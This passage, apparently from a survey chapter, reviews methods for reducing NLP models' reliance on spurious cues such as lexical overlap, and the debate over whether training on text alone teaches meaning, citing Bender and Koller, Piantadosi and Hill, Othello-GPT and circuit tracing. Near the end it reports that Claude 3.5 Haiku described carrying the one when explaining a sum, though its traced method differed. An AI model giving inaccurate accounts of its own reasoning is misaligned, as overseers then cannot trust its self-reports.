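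| Push on the main model's score for "contradiction" | Trained alone | Trained with the cue-only model |
|---|---|---|
| from each of the 36 contradictions | up by 0.67 | up by 0.10 |
| from each of the four counterexamples | down by 0.33 | down by 0.90 |
| total | up by 22.7 | 0 |

When the model is trained alone, its training updates strongly favour linking "nobody" with contradiction. When it is trained together with the cue-only model, the updates for and against that link cancel out from the start, because the combined prediction already includes it. The main model can then reduce the loss further only by learning something that separates the counterexamples from the other examples containing "nobody".

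To test this on HANS, Clark and colleagues built a cue-only model from features such as the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 67.9%, while its accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.2% to 83.0%. A simpler method weights each item by one minus the probability that the cue-only model gives to the right label. It did slightly better, with 69.2% on HANS and 83.5% on MultiNLI. He, Zha and Wang proposed a product of experts at about the same time as Clark and colleagues.

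This success with weights seems to conflict with the failure of Serrano and colleagues' method. One possible reason is that Serrano's group trained RoBERTa for 15 passes through the data, long enough to fit most of the exceptions, whereas Clark and colleagues used BERT's default settings, which normally mean only a few passes. The two studies also measured different cues.

The product has a weakness when the main model can detect that the cue is unreliable for certain items. In an experiment with a planted cue, the main model learned to cancel out the cue-only model's prediction on such items. When Clark and colleagues then used the main model alone, it gave the label suggested by the cue an average probability of 22.5%, compared with 33% for an unbiased model, because it had learned to avoid that label instead of ignoring the cue.

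They therefore trained the main model to set how much weight the cue-only model gets on each item, and added a penalty to keep that weight from falling to zero. This version did best on SQuAD paragraphs with a misleading sentence added, where F1 rose from 42.5 to 51.8, but on ordinary SQuAD questions F1 fell from 80.6 to 75.9. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because they chose the strength of the penalty using the test set. They also designed the cue-only model around a known property of the added sentences, and with a less tailored one F1 rose only to 48.3.

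Clark and colleagues point out that the main model also effectively learns from less data, because items that the cue-only model already gets right contribute little to training.

### Finding the exceptions without naming the cue

Clark and colleagues' method requires someone to identify the cue and build a model of it. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) replaces the hand-built model with a weak one trained in the ordinary way on the whole task, in the hope that it will find the easy patterns. But the weak model may also learn some of the core feature, and training on the product of the two models' predictions then discourages the main model from learning that part of the feature.

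Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, use a weak model only to select training items. They call an item forgettable if the model gets it right at some point in training and wrong later, or never gets it right. For MultiNLI, they made five training passes with a classifier that ignores word order and collected 63,390 forgettable items, about 16% of the training set. They then fine-tuned BERT on all the data, and again on the forgettable items alone.

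The forgettable items include many counterexamples. In MultiNLI as a whole, 31.5% of contradictions contain a negation word such as "not" or "never", compared with 10.4% of other items. Among the forgettable items, 9.9% of contradictions and 11.5% of other items contain one.

The second stage raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.9% to 70.5% and lowered it on MultiNLI from 84.4% to 83.1%. Training on the same number of random items in the second stage raised the HANS score only to 63.6%, so the gain came from the choice of items, not the extra training. On PAWS, accuracy rose from 34.5% to 48.8%, but it varied a lot between runs. The first stage is essential, because BERT did badly when Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained it on the forgettable items alone.

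The same retrained model did no better on three other tests, including the MultiNLI items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. To raise accuracy on those items from 76.5% to 78.0%, the researchers had to select the forgettable items with a model that saw only the hypothesis. So the method doesn't need a list of cues, but the choice of weak model still determines which cues it corrects.

### What remains inside the model

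If a fine-tuned model already encodes the core feature, changing how the model uses that feature may be enough. Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed, keeps the rest of the network fixed and retrains only the final classifier on data balanced between groups. This takes little compute, but balancing the data requires knowing which group each example belongs to.

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, try to change the representations themselves. Their method, InterpoLL, has three steps:

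1. Train a small model on the task. Treat the training items it gets wrong as minority examples and the rest as majority examples.
2. While training the main model, pair each majority example with a random minority example that has the same label.
3. Replace the majority example's representation with a mixture of the two, z = (1 − λ)·z_majority + λ·z_minority, where λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. Keep the label, and leave the minority examples as they are.

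Suppose the majority example is an entailment whose sentences share nearly all their words, and it is mixed with an entailment whose sentences share few. Mixing weakens the word-overlap cue but keeps any features the two examples have in common as entailments, which encourages the classifier to rely on those features.

Korakakis and colleagues compared InterpoLL with earlier methods on BERT base, averaging five runs. The first three columns give accuracy in per cent. The stress tests are NLI items altered with distractions, noise and other changes. The last column shows how easily a classifier can detect lexical overlap in the model's representations, and higher numbers mean easier detection.

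| Method | MultiNLI | HANS | Stress tests | Detectability of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 84.9 | 62.4 | 62.9 | 2.9 |
| product of experts | 83.8 | 69.7 | 61.9 | 3.9 |
| last-layer retraining | 84.4 | 72.3 | 63.1 | 3.0 |
| weak model, cue not named | 83.8 | 71.8 | 62.3 | 3.4 |
| InterpoLL | 84.6 | 75.6 | 66.5 | 2.7 |

The three older methods gained 7 to 10 points on HANS but almost nothing on the stress tests. InterpoLL improved results on both and added only about one to four hours of training.

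The last column shows that a model can rely less on a cue while still encoding it. The product of experts even made overlap easier to detect, perhaps because a model has to encode a cue to compensate for it. Korakakis and colleagues say InterpoLL reduces the presence of cues in the representations, but the difference from ordinary training (2.7 against 2.9) is smaller than the variation between runs.

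Methods that learn from a weak model's errors may also learn from mislabelled items, because a weak model gets those wrong too. When Korakakis and colleagues gave 5% of the training items wrong labels, InterpoLL's accuracy on MultiNLI fell to 64.8%. Accuracy with ordinary training fell to 41.8%, and the four other methods they tested did even worse. These drops are strangely large for so few wrong labels, so this part of the study needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

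### Taking the names out of the question

The remedies so far deal mainly with cues in a task dataset. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* targets associations from pre-training, and its method, CAPT, removes the words that carry them. GPT-4o-mini replaces each event in a question with a symbol, so "husbands set the alarm" might become "A = 1". A program assigns the letters at random so that no letter can become a cue. The researchers fine-tune a smaller model on the rewritten questions, and rewrite new questions the same way before the model answers them.

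They tested it on PrOntoQA, a set of logic questions, in three versions with the same logic: one whose facts agree with common sense, one with terms swapped so that the facts don't ("anti-sense"), and one with nonsense words. Without fine-tuning or written reasoning, GPT-4o got 85% of the common-sense questions right but only 67% of the anti-sense ones. The table shows the effect of fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-3B when the model gave only a final answer.

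| Training | Common sense | Anti-sense | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, ordinary | 99.75 | 61.5 | 71.25 |
| 100 questions, CAPT | 89.0 | 83.75 | 88.75 |
| 90% of the dataset, ordinary | 100 | 58.0 | 77.25 |
| 90% of the dataset, CAPT | 99.25 | 91.5 | 95.5 |

Ordinary training on far more questions did not improve performance on the anti-sense version, which is expected if every new question has the same cue. CAPT improved it greatly, but with 100 training questions it lowered the score on the common-sense version by almost 11 points. The paper reports a drop of no more than 3%, which is true only with the larger training set.

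CAPT suits tasks in which the names make no difference to the answer. It would not help decide whether a sleeping man can inspect a uniform, because the answer depends on what "sleeping" and "inspect" mean. Its designers have to know in advance that the names are irrelevant, just as Clark and colleagues had to know about lexical overlap.

### A remedy or a larger model

Bandel and colleagues found that larger models trained for longer rely less on lexical overlap, even without any special method. The best of them did so well on the overlap part of HANS that a remedy could improve their results only a little. Using a larger model also requires no knowledge of the cue and usually raises accuracy on ordinary items, whereas most remedies lower it slightly.

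A larger model can also match the overall HANS score of a smaller model trained with a remedy. In Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' experiments, BERT large with ordinary training scored 70.6%, almost the same as BERT base after its second stage of training. On PAWS, BERT large scored 36.0%, against 48.8% for the retrained base model. Korakakis and colleagues' results show a similar difference between the two tests over a wider range of model sizes.

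| Model | Training | HANS (% correct) | PAWS (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base (110 million parameters) | ordinary | 62.4 | 33.8 |
| BERT base | InterpoLL | 75.6 | 56.9 |
| BERT large (340 million) | ordinary | 73.8 | 42.9 |
| T5-3B (3 billion) | ordinary | 78.9 | 51.2 |
| T5-3B | InterpoLL | 84.5 | 65.1 |

With ordinary training, T5-3B beat the much smaller BERT base with InterpoLL on HANS but lost to it on PAWS. T5 also differs from BERT in its design and pre-training, so size alone may not explain its scores. But InterpoLL still raised the largest model's PAWS score by 14 points, so greater size had not made the method unnecessary at this scale.

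The models retrained in these studies had at most about 3 billion parameters, and nearly all the tests were classification tasks with a fixed set of labels. A chat model's patterns are harder to correct this way because its post-training data has no labels to balance and few clear groups. Adding counterexamples helped with Tülu 3's denials of real inventions, but Murray and colleagues first had to notice the pattern and trace it to its source.

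## What do models learn from unlabelled text beyond word associations?

Removing a spurious cue helps only if the model has something better to use. A fine-tuned model has to get much of that from pre-training. Some researchers argue on theoretical grounds that training on unlabelled text can't teach a model what words mean. Others think it can teach a good part of it, and a growing number of experiments examine models' internals to test this.

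### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. By form they mean anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. By meaning they mean the relation between form and something outside language, which they write as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of communicative intents, which are the things speakers want to convey or achieve. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. For example, someone who hears "Open the window!" understands it once they work out what the speaker wants done.

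Bender and Koller add a second relation, C, between an expression and its conventional meaning, which stays the same in every context. Conventional meaning can differ a lot from what the speaker intends to convey. In "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon for the camera", the listener has to work out that "a Napoleon" is a pose with one hand inside the coat. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the first linguistic meaning and the second speaker meaning. Bender and Koller claim that a learner can't get either from form alone.

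Their main illustration is a story in which two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

The octopus can make small talk without trouble. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can't follow them because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages, and A accepts this because she assumes that anyone who writes English means something by it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't give her a useful answer.

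Bender and Koller use the octopus story to make two claims. The first, that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from several objects in front of it, is hard to dispute. The second, that its replies would eventually expose it, has held up poorly. When they tried the bear message on GPT-2, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!", but current chat models usually give usable advice in such cases.

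The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment heard only two islanders chatting, while pre-training text contains a great deal about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller say the amount of text doesn't matter, because people keep forming new intents and the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But this assumes that a learner without access to meaning can only memorise whole exchanges. A learner that had picked up how statements about sticks, ropes and sharp points relate to one another could compose a new reply, even if it had never seen a stick.

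They make the same argument about programming languages, imagining a model that is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and then asked to run a program. They say their point is that this test is ridiculous, because nothing in the training data shows what running a program does. They also cite research showing that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and that toddlers learn the name of an object more readily from someone who is paying attention to it with them.

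Bender and Koller's argument is narrower than its title claim suggests, because it covers only models trained purely on form. They say it does not apply to a model fine-tuned on NLI or reading comprehension, because the labels show how pieces of text are related in meaning. Photographs paired with text would also help a model learn meaning. Unit tests, which check whether code gives the right output, would help too if the model could recognise and interpret them. Post-training on people's preferences and on rewards for correct answers goes beyond form in a similar way, so their conclusion applies to a pre-trained model but not straightforwardly to a chat model.

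They also accept that BERT has "probably learned something about meaning", though they call it an incomplete reflection of meaning. They cite BERT's failures on HANS and on the balanced argument test to show how easy it is to overestimate what it has learned. Those failures are good evidence that a high score need not reflect meaning. They are weaker evidence about what models can learn from form in principle, because RoBERTa large later correctly answered most of the overlap items that BERT had failed.

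### The stochastic parrot

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) extended this argument into a wider criticism of large models. They ask in their subtitle whether language models can be too big. They list BERT (2019), with 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text, and Google's Switch-C (2021), with 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes. In two years, the largest models grew about 4,600-fold in parameters and 47-fold in training text.

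In their critique of over-parameterisation, Sagawa and colleagues argued that a model with enough parameters can memorise the exceptions to a cue. Bender and colleagues object to size for different reasons. They are concerned about the money, energy and research effort that larger models require, and about the text needed to train them, which nobody has read.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a larger collection of text is not necessarily more varied. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training data by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users in a 2016 survey were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filters can narrow the range further. One large web collection excludes every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them to do with sex. This removes pornography, but also pages written by and for gay and transgender people.

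"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses the term "documentation debt" for the situation where a dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. The paper recommends budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as the budget covers. Developers have not done this, but research on cues gives some support to the case for documentation. Kang and Choi could count word pairings because the Pile is public, and Murray and colleagues could trace Tülu 3's habits because Ai2 published its post-training data. Nobody outside Anthropic can trace Claude Haiku's rejection of 5+8=13 to its training data in the same way.

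Bender and colleagues make a stronger claim about understanding than the evidence they cite supports. They write that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models do tasks meant to test it, and that removing spurious cues from the test data can show this. They cite Niven and Kao's balanced argument test and Le Bras and colleagues' filtered datasets. Both studies tested models after fine-tuning on particular datasets, and a model that follows a cue on one task may still have learned other things that it doesn't use there.

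Their account of apparent coherence is more persuasive. People interpret language by guessing what the speaker believes and intends, and they do this automatically, even with text that no one meant. A reader can therefore find a coherent message in a model's output without the model having had one. They describe a language model as a system for stitching together sequences of words it has observed, according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.)

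Fluency can also hide errors. A machine translation system rendered a Palestinian man's Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. A garbled translation might have led them to question it. The example shows that fluent output is poor evidence of understanding, but not that a model has learned nothing about meaning. Researchers can only find out what a model has learned by examining it.

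### What a learner can and can't work out from tests

Bender and Koller's case rests on thought experiments. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues formalised the one about programs in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). Real code contains assertions, such as a line that checks whether x equals 3 after an earlier line sets it to 3. Programmers mostly write assertions that pass, so assertions carry indirect information about what the code means. Sentences can also carry indirect information about meaning, because people tend to say things that are true.

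To see how far this information could take a learner, they make it far more generous than any real text. The learner may ask, for any two expressions e and e′ and any surrounding context κ, whether the two have the same value there:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise

The learner has to produce a representation of an expression after finitely many queries about it. A second program, which can't make queries, then compares two such representations and has to determine whether the expressions are equal in a given context. If the second program is always right, the learner has "emulated" the language's meaning.

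In some languages, a learner can give expressions with the same value the same representation. Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if every expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as in simple arithmetic, where "2+6" is always 8. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, queries whether each one equals the given expression, and uses the position of the first match as the representation. The first match for both "2+6" and "4+4" is "8", so they get the same number and are easy to compare.

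It is impossible for some languages in which values depend on context. Their example is a family of small programs, each of which prints whether a number *n* is less than a constant M. The number *n* changes from program to program, while M stays the same. The learner doesn't know M, which may be infinite, and has to work out when "n < M" has the same value as "True".

Suppose the learner asks about *n* = 1, 10 and 1,000, and the two are equal every time. These answers are consistent with an infinite M, for which the two are always equal, but also with an M of 1,001, for which they differ in every program with *n* of 1,001 or more. For any finite set of questions, some finite M would produce the same answers as an infinite one, so the learner will be wrong about one of them.

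Merrill and colleagues conclude that assertions don't provide enough information to emulate meaning fully. They expect something similar to hold for natural languages, but say they have proved nothing about them. Their standard also allows no mistakes, so no human speaker would meet it.

The proof depends heavily on *n* having no upper limit. They note that with a fixed maximum, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions if *n* can be up to a million. A person who knew how to run programs, but could see only the results of these tests, would be no better than the learner at telling an infinite M from a very large one. The proof shows that finite evidence can't settle a question about unlimited cases, and this limit applies to all learning from experience, including learning from text.

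Merrill and colleagues' positive result is that, for at least some languages, a learner can recover which expressions mean the same thing from text-like evidence. This result receives less attention, but it contradicts the broadest version of Bender and Koller's claim. The learner still wouldn't know what the expressions refer to, and Merrill and colleagues agree that if meaning is the link from words to objects in the world, a system without access to the world can't have it.

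### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Whether Bender and Koller's octopus lacks all meaning or only part of it depends on how much of meaning is reference. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that Bender and Koller assume that reference is important without showing that it is. People use the word "justice" without being able to point to justice, and they can think about an aphid-sized accordion, which doesn't exist, or a perpetual motion machine, which is impossible. "The morning star" and "the evening star" refer to the same planet, yet people once thought they were two different things.

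Even for ordinary objects, a word's meaning seems to depend less on what the word refers to than on how its concept relates to other concepts. Most people picture a postage stamp as a small piece of paper, but they would still recognise stamps that were made of glass, larger than a house, or tracked entirely online. Roughly, something is a stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The concept depends on others, such as payment and delivery, and changes along with them. For example, when credit cards appeared, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

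According to conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. If the theory is right, a model that assigns a high probability to people attaching stamps to letters to have them delivered has already acquired part of the concept of a stamp. A word association is the crudest version of such a relation, since it records that "stamp" and "letter" go together but not how. Piantadosi and Hill say that the training data and training task can't show whether a model also learns the fuller relations, and that finding out requires examining how the model's internal states relate to each other.

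Some researchers think text could contain enough information for a model to learn concepts, because people's concepts produced the text. An astronomer can build a theory of gravity by watching the moon, since gravity causes its movements, and a learner might similarly work back from sentences to the concepts behind them. They cite a study in which a model trained only on text had recovered much of the geometry of colours, with similar colours closer together in its representations. In another, a few examples were enough to match a model's representations to real directions or colours, which suggests that the model had already learned how these relate to each other.

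Piantadosi and Hill concede that the octopus lacks some knowledge, such as what a coconut looks like. They treat this as one missing part of a concept, much as people who used the word "water" before anyone knew it was H₂O were missing one part of that concept. Much of the disagreement is over whether to call what the octopus has a reflection of meaning, as Bender and Koller do, or part of meaning, as Piantadosi and Hill do. The disagreement about communicative intent is substantive, because Piantadosi and Hill think large models probably plan implicitly what they produce, which Bender and colleagues deny.

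*Agentic Large Language Models* describes another reply, by Mandelkern and Linzen. People can refer to the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy without having had contact with them, because they belong to a community that has long used those names. The words of a model trained on that community's writing might refer to things in the same way. By this argument, even the octopus could arguably be talking about coconuts, despite being unable to find one.

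These arguments have not settled the matter. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. The chapter on understanding in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) concludes that scepticism about future models may be premature, because it finds no definitive reason why they could not come to understand language. It also finds no obvious reason to think they would.

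### Learning from shuffled sentences

One experiment suggests that pre-training may teach models less about sentences than good test scores imply. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) describes models pre-trained to fill in gaps, as BERT is, in sentences whose words had been shuffled to varying degrees. After fine-tuning, they did nearly as well on standard tasks as models pre-trained on normal text.

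A shuffled sentence doesn't show who did what to whom, but it still shows which words occur together. Over many sentences, a model can learn more from this than which words pair up. "Tea" and "coffee" both often appear with "cup", "drink" and "hot", so a model can learn that they are similar even if they seldom appear in the same sentence. Such patterns, which the study calls higher-order distributional statistics, go beyond word associations but capture much less than grammar. The study concludes that they largely explain why this kind of pre-training works.

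The conclusion depends on the tasks. Models also give most NLI examples the same label when the words in the test sentences are shuffled, so many standard items evidently don't require word order, and a model that had never learned it would lose few points on them. Fine-tuning on normal sentences may also teach some of what shuffled pre-training left out. The result shows that standard scores are poor evidence that a model has learned grammar from unlabelled text. It can't show that a model pre-trained on normal text has learned none, and the study calls for harder tasks and better probes. In a test by Warstadt and colleagues, RoBERTa-base usually sorted sentences by a grammatical rule when a surface rule would have worked equally well, which is one reason to think that such a model does learn some grammar.

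### Rules of thumb for sums and planets

Models may also learn a large collection of narrow rules, which go beyond word associations but fall short of a general method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) traces how several language models do simple arithmetic and finds such a collection, which it calls a "bag of heuristics". A small set of neurons, the individual units of the network, does much of the computation. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the numbers, such as a result within a certain range, and raises the probability of the answers that fit. No single neuron does the whole calculation, but together they usually produce the right answer.

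Unlike spurious cues, these rules are relevant to the answer. Knowing that a sum lies between 150 and 180 helps determine what it is, whereas the word "nobody" has no such connection to a contradiction. But a collection of rules can have gaps that a general method would not, which would fit the uneven arithmetic of models like GPT-J.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that made good predictions had learned a general law. They trained a network on simulated orbits until it could predict accurately where a planet would go next, then fine-tuned it to predict the force acting on the planet, which Newton's law of gravity determines. The model did not apply anything like that law. The formula that best described its force predictions made no physical sense, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

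This qualifies Piantadosi and Hill's comparison with the moon, because a learner can predict the movements gravity produces without recovering gravity. However, the network had seen only the positions of planets. A language model is trained on text that states the law of gravity and explains what it is for, so it doesn't have to discover the law from orbits. Fine-tuning also shows only the knowledge a model readily applies to a new task, which may be less than all it encodes.

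### Similar words or similar meaning

A more direct test of word overlap asks whether a model represents two sentences as similar because they share words or because they mean the same. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, used sets of three sentences, such as these:

| Role | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Anchor | People standing near a table with open pizza boxes. |
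| Paraphrase | Individuals are positioned close to a table with open pizza boxes. |
| Distractor | People standing near a table with closed pizza boxes. |

At each layer of a model, they computed one representation per sentence, either by averaging over its words or by taking the last one. A model passes on a set if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

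d(anchor, paraphrase) < min{d(anchor, distractor), d(paraphrase, distractor)}

If the three distances had nothing to do with meaning or wording, a model would pass a third of the time. The models tested were versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with and without post-training, and two embedding models. Developers train embedding models specifically to give texts with similar meanings similar representations, and search engines use them to find relevant documents.

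Overlap caused errors at every depth in every model. Later layers did better, and post-training helped mainly in those layers, but the effect remained. The embedding models were almost perfect on one of the two datasets, in which the distractor usually names a different person or place. On the other, which includes the pizza boxes, they did well when the main object changed but much worse when only a property or relation changed, as when a motorcycle is parked outside a building instead of inside.

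Rizwan and colleagues tested whether a model gradually turns words into meaning from one layer to the next. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover each word from its representation at each layer. The words were easy to recover in the early layers, hardest around the middle and somewhat easier again later. Performance on several tests of sentence meaning also dipped around the middle, so the layers where the exact words are least accessible are not the ones that represent meaning best.

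The test probably overstates how badly the models confuse wording with meaning. The distractor above shares most of the anchor's meaning as well as most of its words. Both describe people near a table with pizza boxes, so a sensible measure of similarity could place them close together. A single averaged representation is also a crude summary of what a model has available. When a model answers a question about the boxes, it can use its representation of the word "open" directly. Rizwan and colleagues acknowledge that probes show what information can be recovered from a representation, but don't establish what causes the model's behaviour.

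The results matter more where people use such distances directly. The program BERTScore grades a machine-written summary by comparing its representations with those of a reference text. Rizwan and colleagues gave it real summaries and texts that reused the wording without summarising the document. BERTScore scored the false summary at least as high as the real one in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which grades a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, did so in 20%.

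They also found that wording matters in model editing, which changes one fact in a model by adjusting its parameters. After an edit, the model's top answer to unrelated questions changed in 56.6% of cases when the question was worded like the edited fact, and in 49.3% when it was worded differently. The larger problem is that the edit changed about half of the unrelated answers with either wording.

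### Changing a model from the inside

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Even if a classifier can predict the position of every piece on a game board from a model's representations, the model may not use those positions to choose its moves. To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change it in the representations and see whether the output changes accordingly.

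In 2022, Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its training data consisted of lists of moves, with no picture of the board and no statement of the rules. They then trained probes that identified, from the network's internal numbers, which squares were empty and which player held the others. When they altered those numbers so that the probes' output matched a different board, the network predicted moves that would be legal on that board, even for positions that could never arise in a real game.

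Associations between moves would not produce this, since no game in the training data contained such positions. The intervention is good evidence that the network had learned something about the board and used it. It is less clear whether the network had learned the board exactly as a player sees it. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned an Othello model to report the board, it often got squares wrong, but the errors left the same moves legal. The model seems to have represented what it needed for its task and represented the rest less precisely.

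Othello is also a very favourable case. The list of moves completely determines the board, and the game has a few exact rules. Ordinary text leaves most of the situation unstated, and a model can often predict the next word from the previous few. The experiment shows that learning to predict sequences can produce a usable representation of the situation they describe, but not how often this happens with language.

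Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in 2025, applies the same approach to a chat model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers replaced parts of the network with a simplified copy whose units are easier to interpret, then traced how those units influenced one another and the answer. In one case, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Units for Texas became active first and then contributed to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas units and activated the California ones instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

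A direct link between "Dallas" and "Austin" can't explain that change, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". The model must have relied at least partly on an intermediate step. A model that completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Toronto" has failed to learn this kind of relation. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, units for the rhyme word were active before it began the second line, and suppressing them changed how the line ended. That supports Piantadosi and Hill's guess about planning, at least over the length of a line.

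When traced, the model's method of addition looked more like a bag of heuristics. One path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school, so the explanation it had learned to give did not match the method it had learned to use.

Each of these traces explains how the model handled a single prompt. Anthropic reported that the method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, so the published cases don't show how much of the model's behaviour works like this. The simplified copy may also differ from the original network, so the interventions on the original are the most convincing evidence. And because Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training, we can't tell from the traces which of these mechanisms came from unlabelled text.

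### What solved problems show

Epoch AI, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* that by September 2026 these systems were solving open research problems in mathematics. No dataset cue explains this, because nobody had written down the answers and there were no answer options to give them away.

Such results rule out the claim that these systems only repeat associations they have seen. They are weaker evidence about what models learn from unlabelled text. After pre-training, developers train systems with rewards for correct answers, which provide information beyond form. Bender and Koller say their argument doesn't cover a learner with that kind of help. A system may also make many attempts at a problem and keep the one that passes a check, so the result reflects the search and the checking as well as what the model has learned.

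Mathematics is the subject in which reference matters least. A prime number is defined almost entirely by its relations to other numbers, so a model can learn most of what there is to know about primes from text. Models' success in mathematics fits Piantadosi and Hill's theory well, but it is weaker evidence that the theory holds for coconuts, or for any other subject where writers relied on things their readers could see.

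A model that has learned a skill may still rely on spurious cues elsewhere. Claude Haiku 4.5 could do arithmetic but still rejected 2+5=7 when a question was worded in a certain way. Similarly, a system that can prove a theorem won't necessarily ignore an irrelevant name in a patient's notes, because it may have learned the two things separately and from different data.

Critics can respond to results of this kind by asking, as Bender and colleagues did in 2021, whether researchers learn anything about understanding from a model that does well on language tests by manipulating form, or are only led "down the garden path". The question is fair for a benchmark whose answers leak, but it has less force against a valid proof, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the system found it.

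Bender and her co-authors also argue that communication requires someone who intends something and is accountable for its truth, and that a language model has neither intent nor accountability, whatever its scores. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna still describe language models as machines that produce synthetic text. No mathematical result could refute a claim about intent and accountability, and for the same reason the claim gives little help in predicting which questions a model will get wrong.
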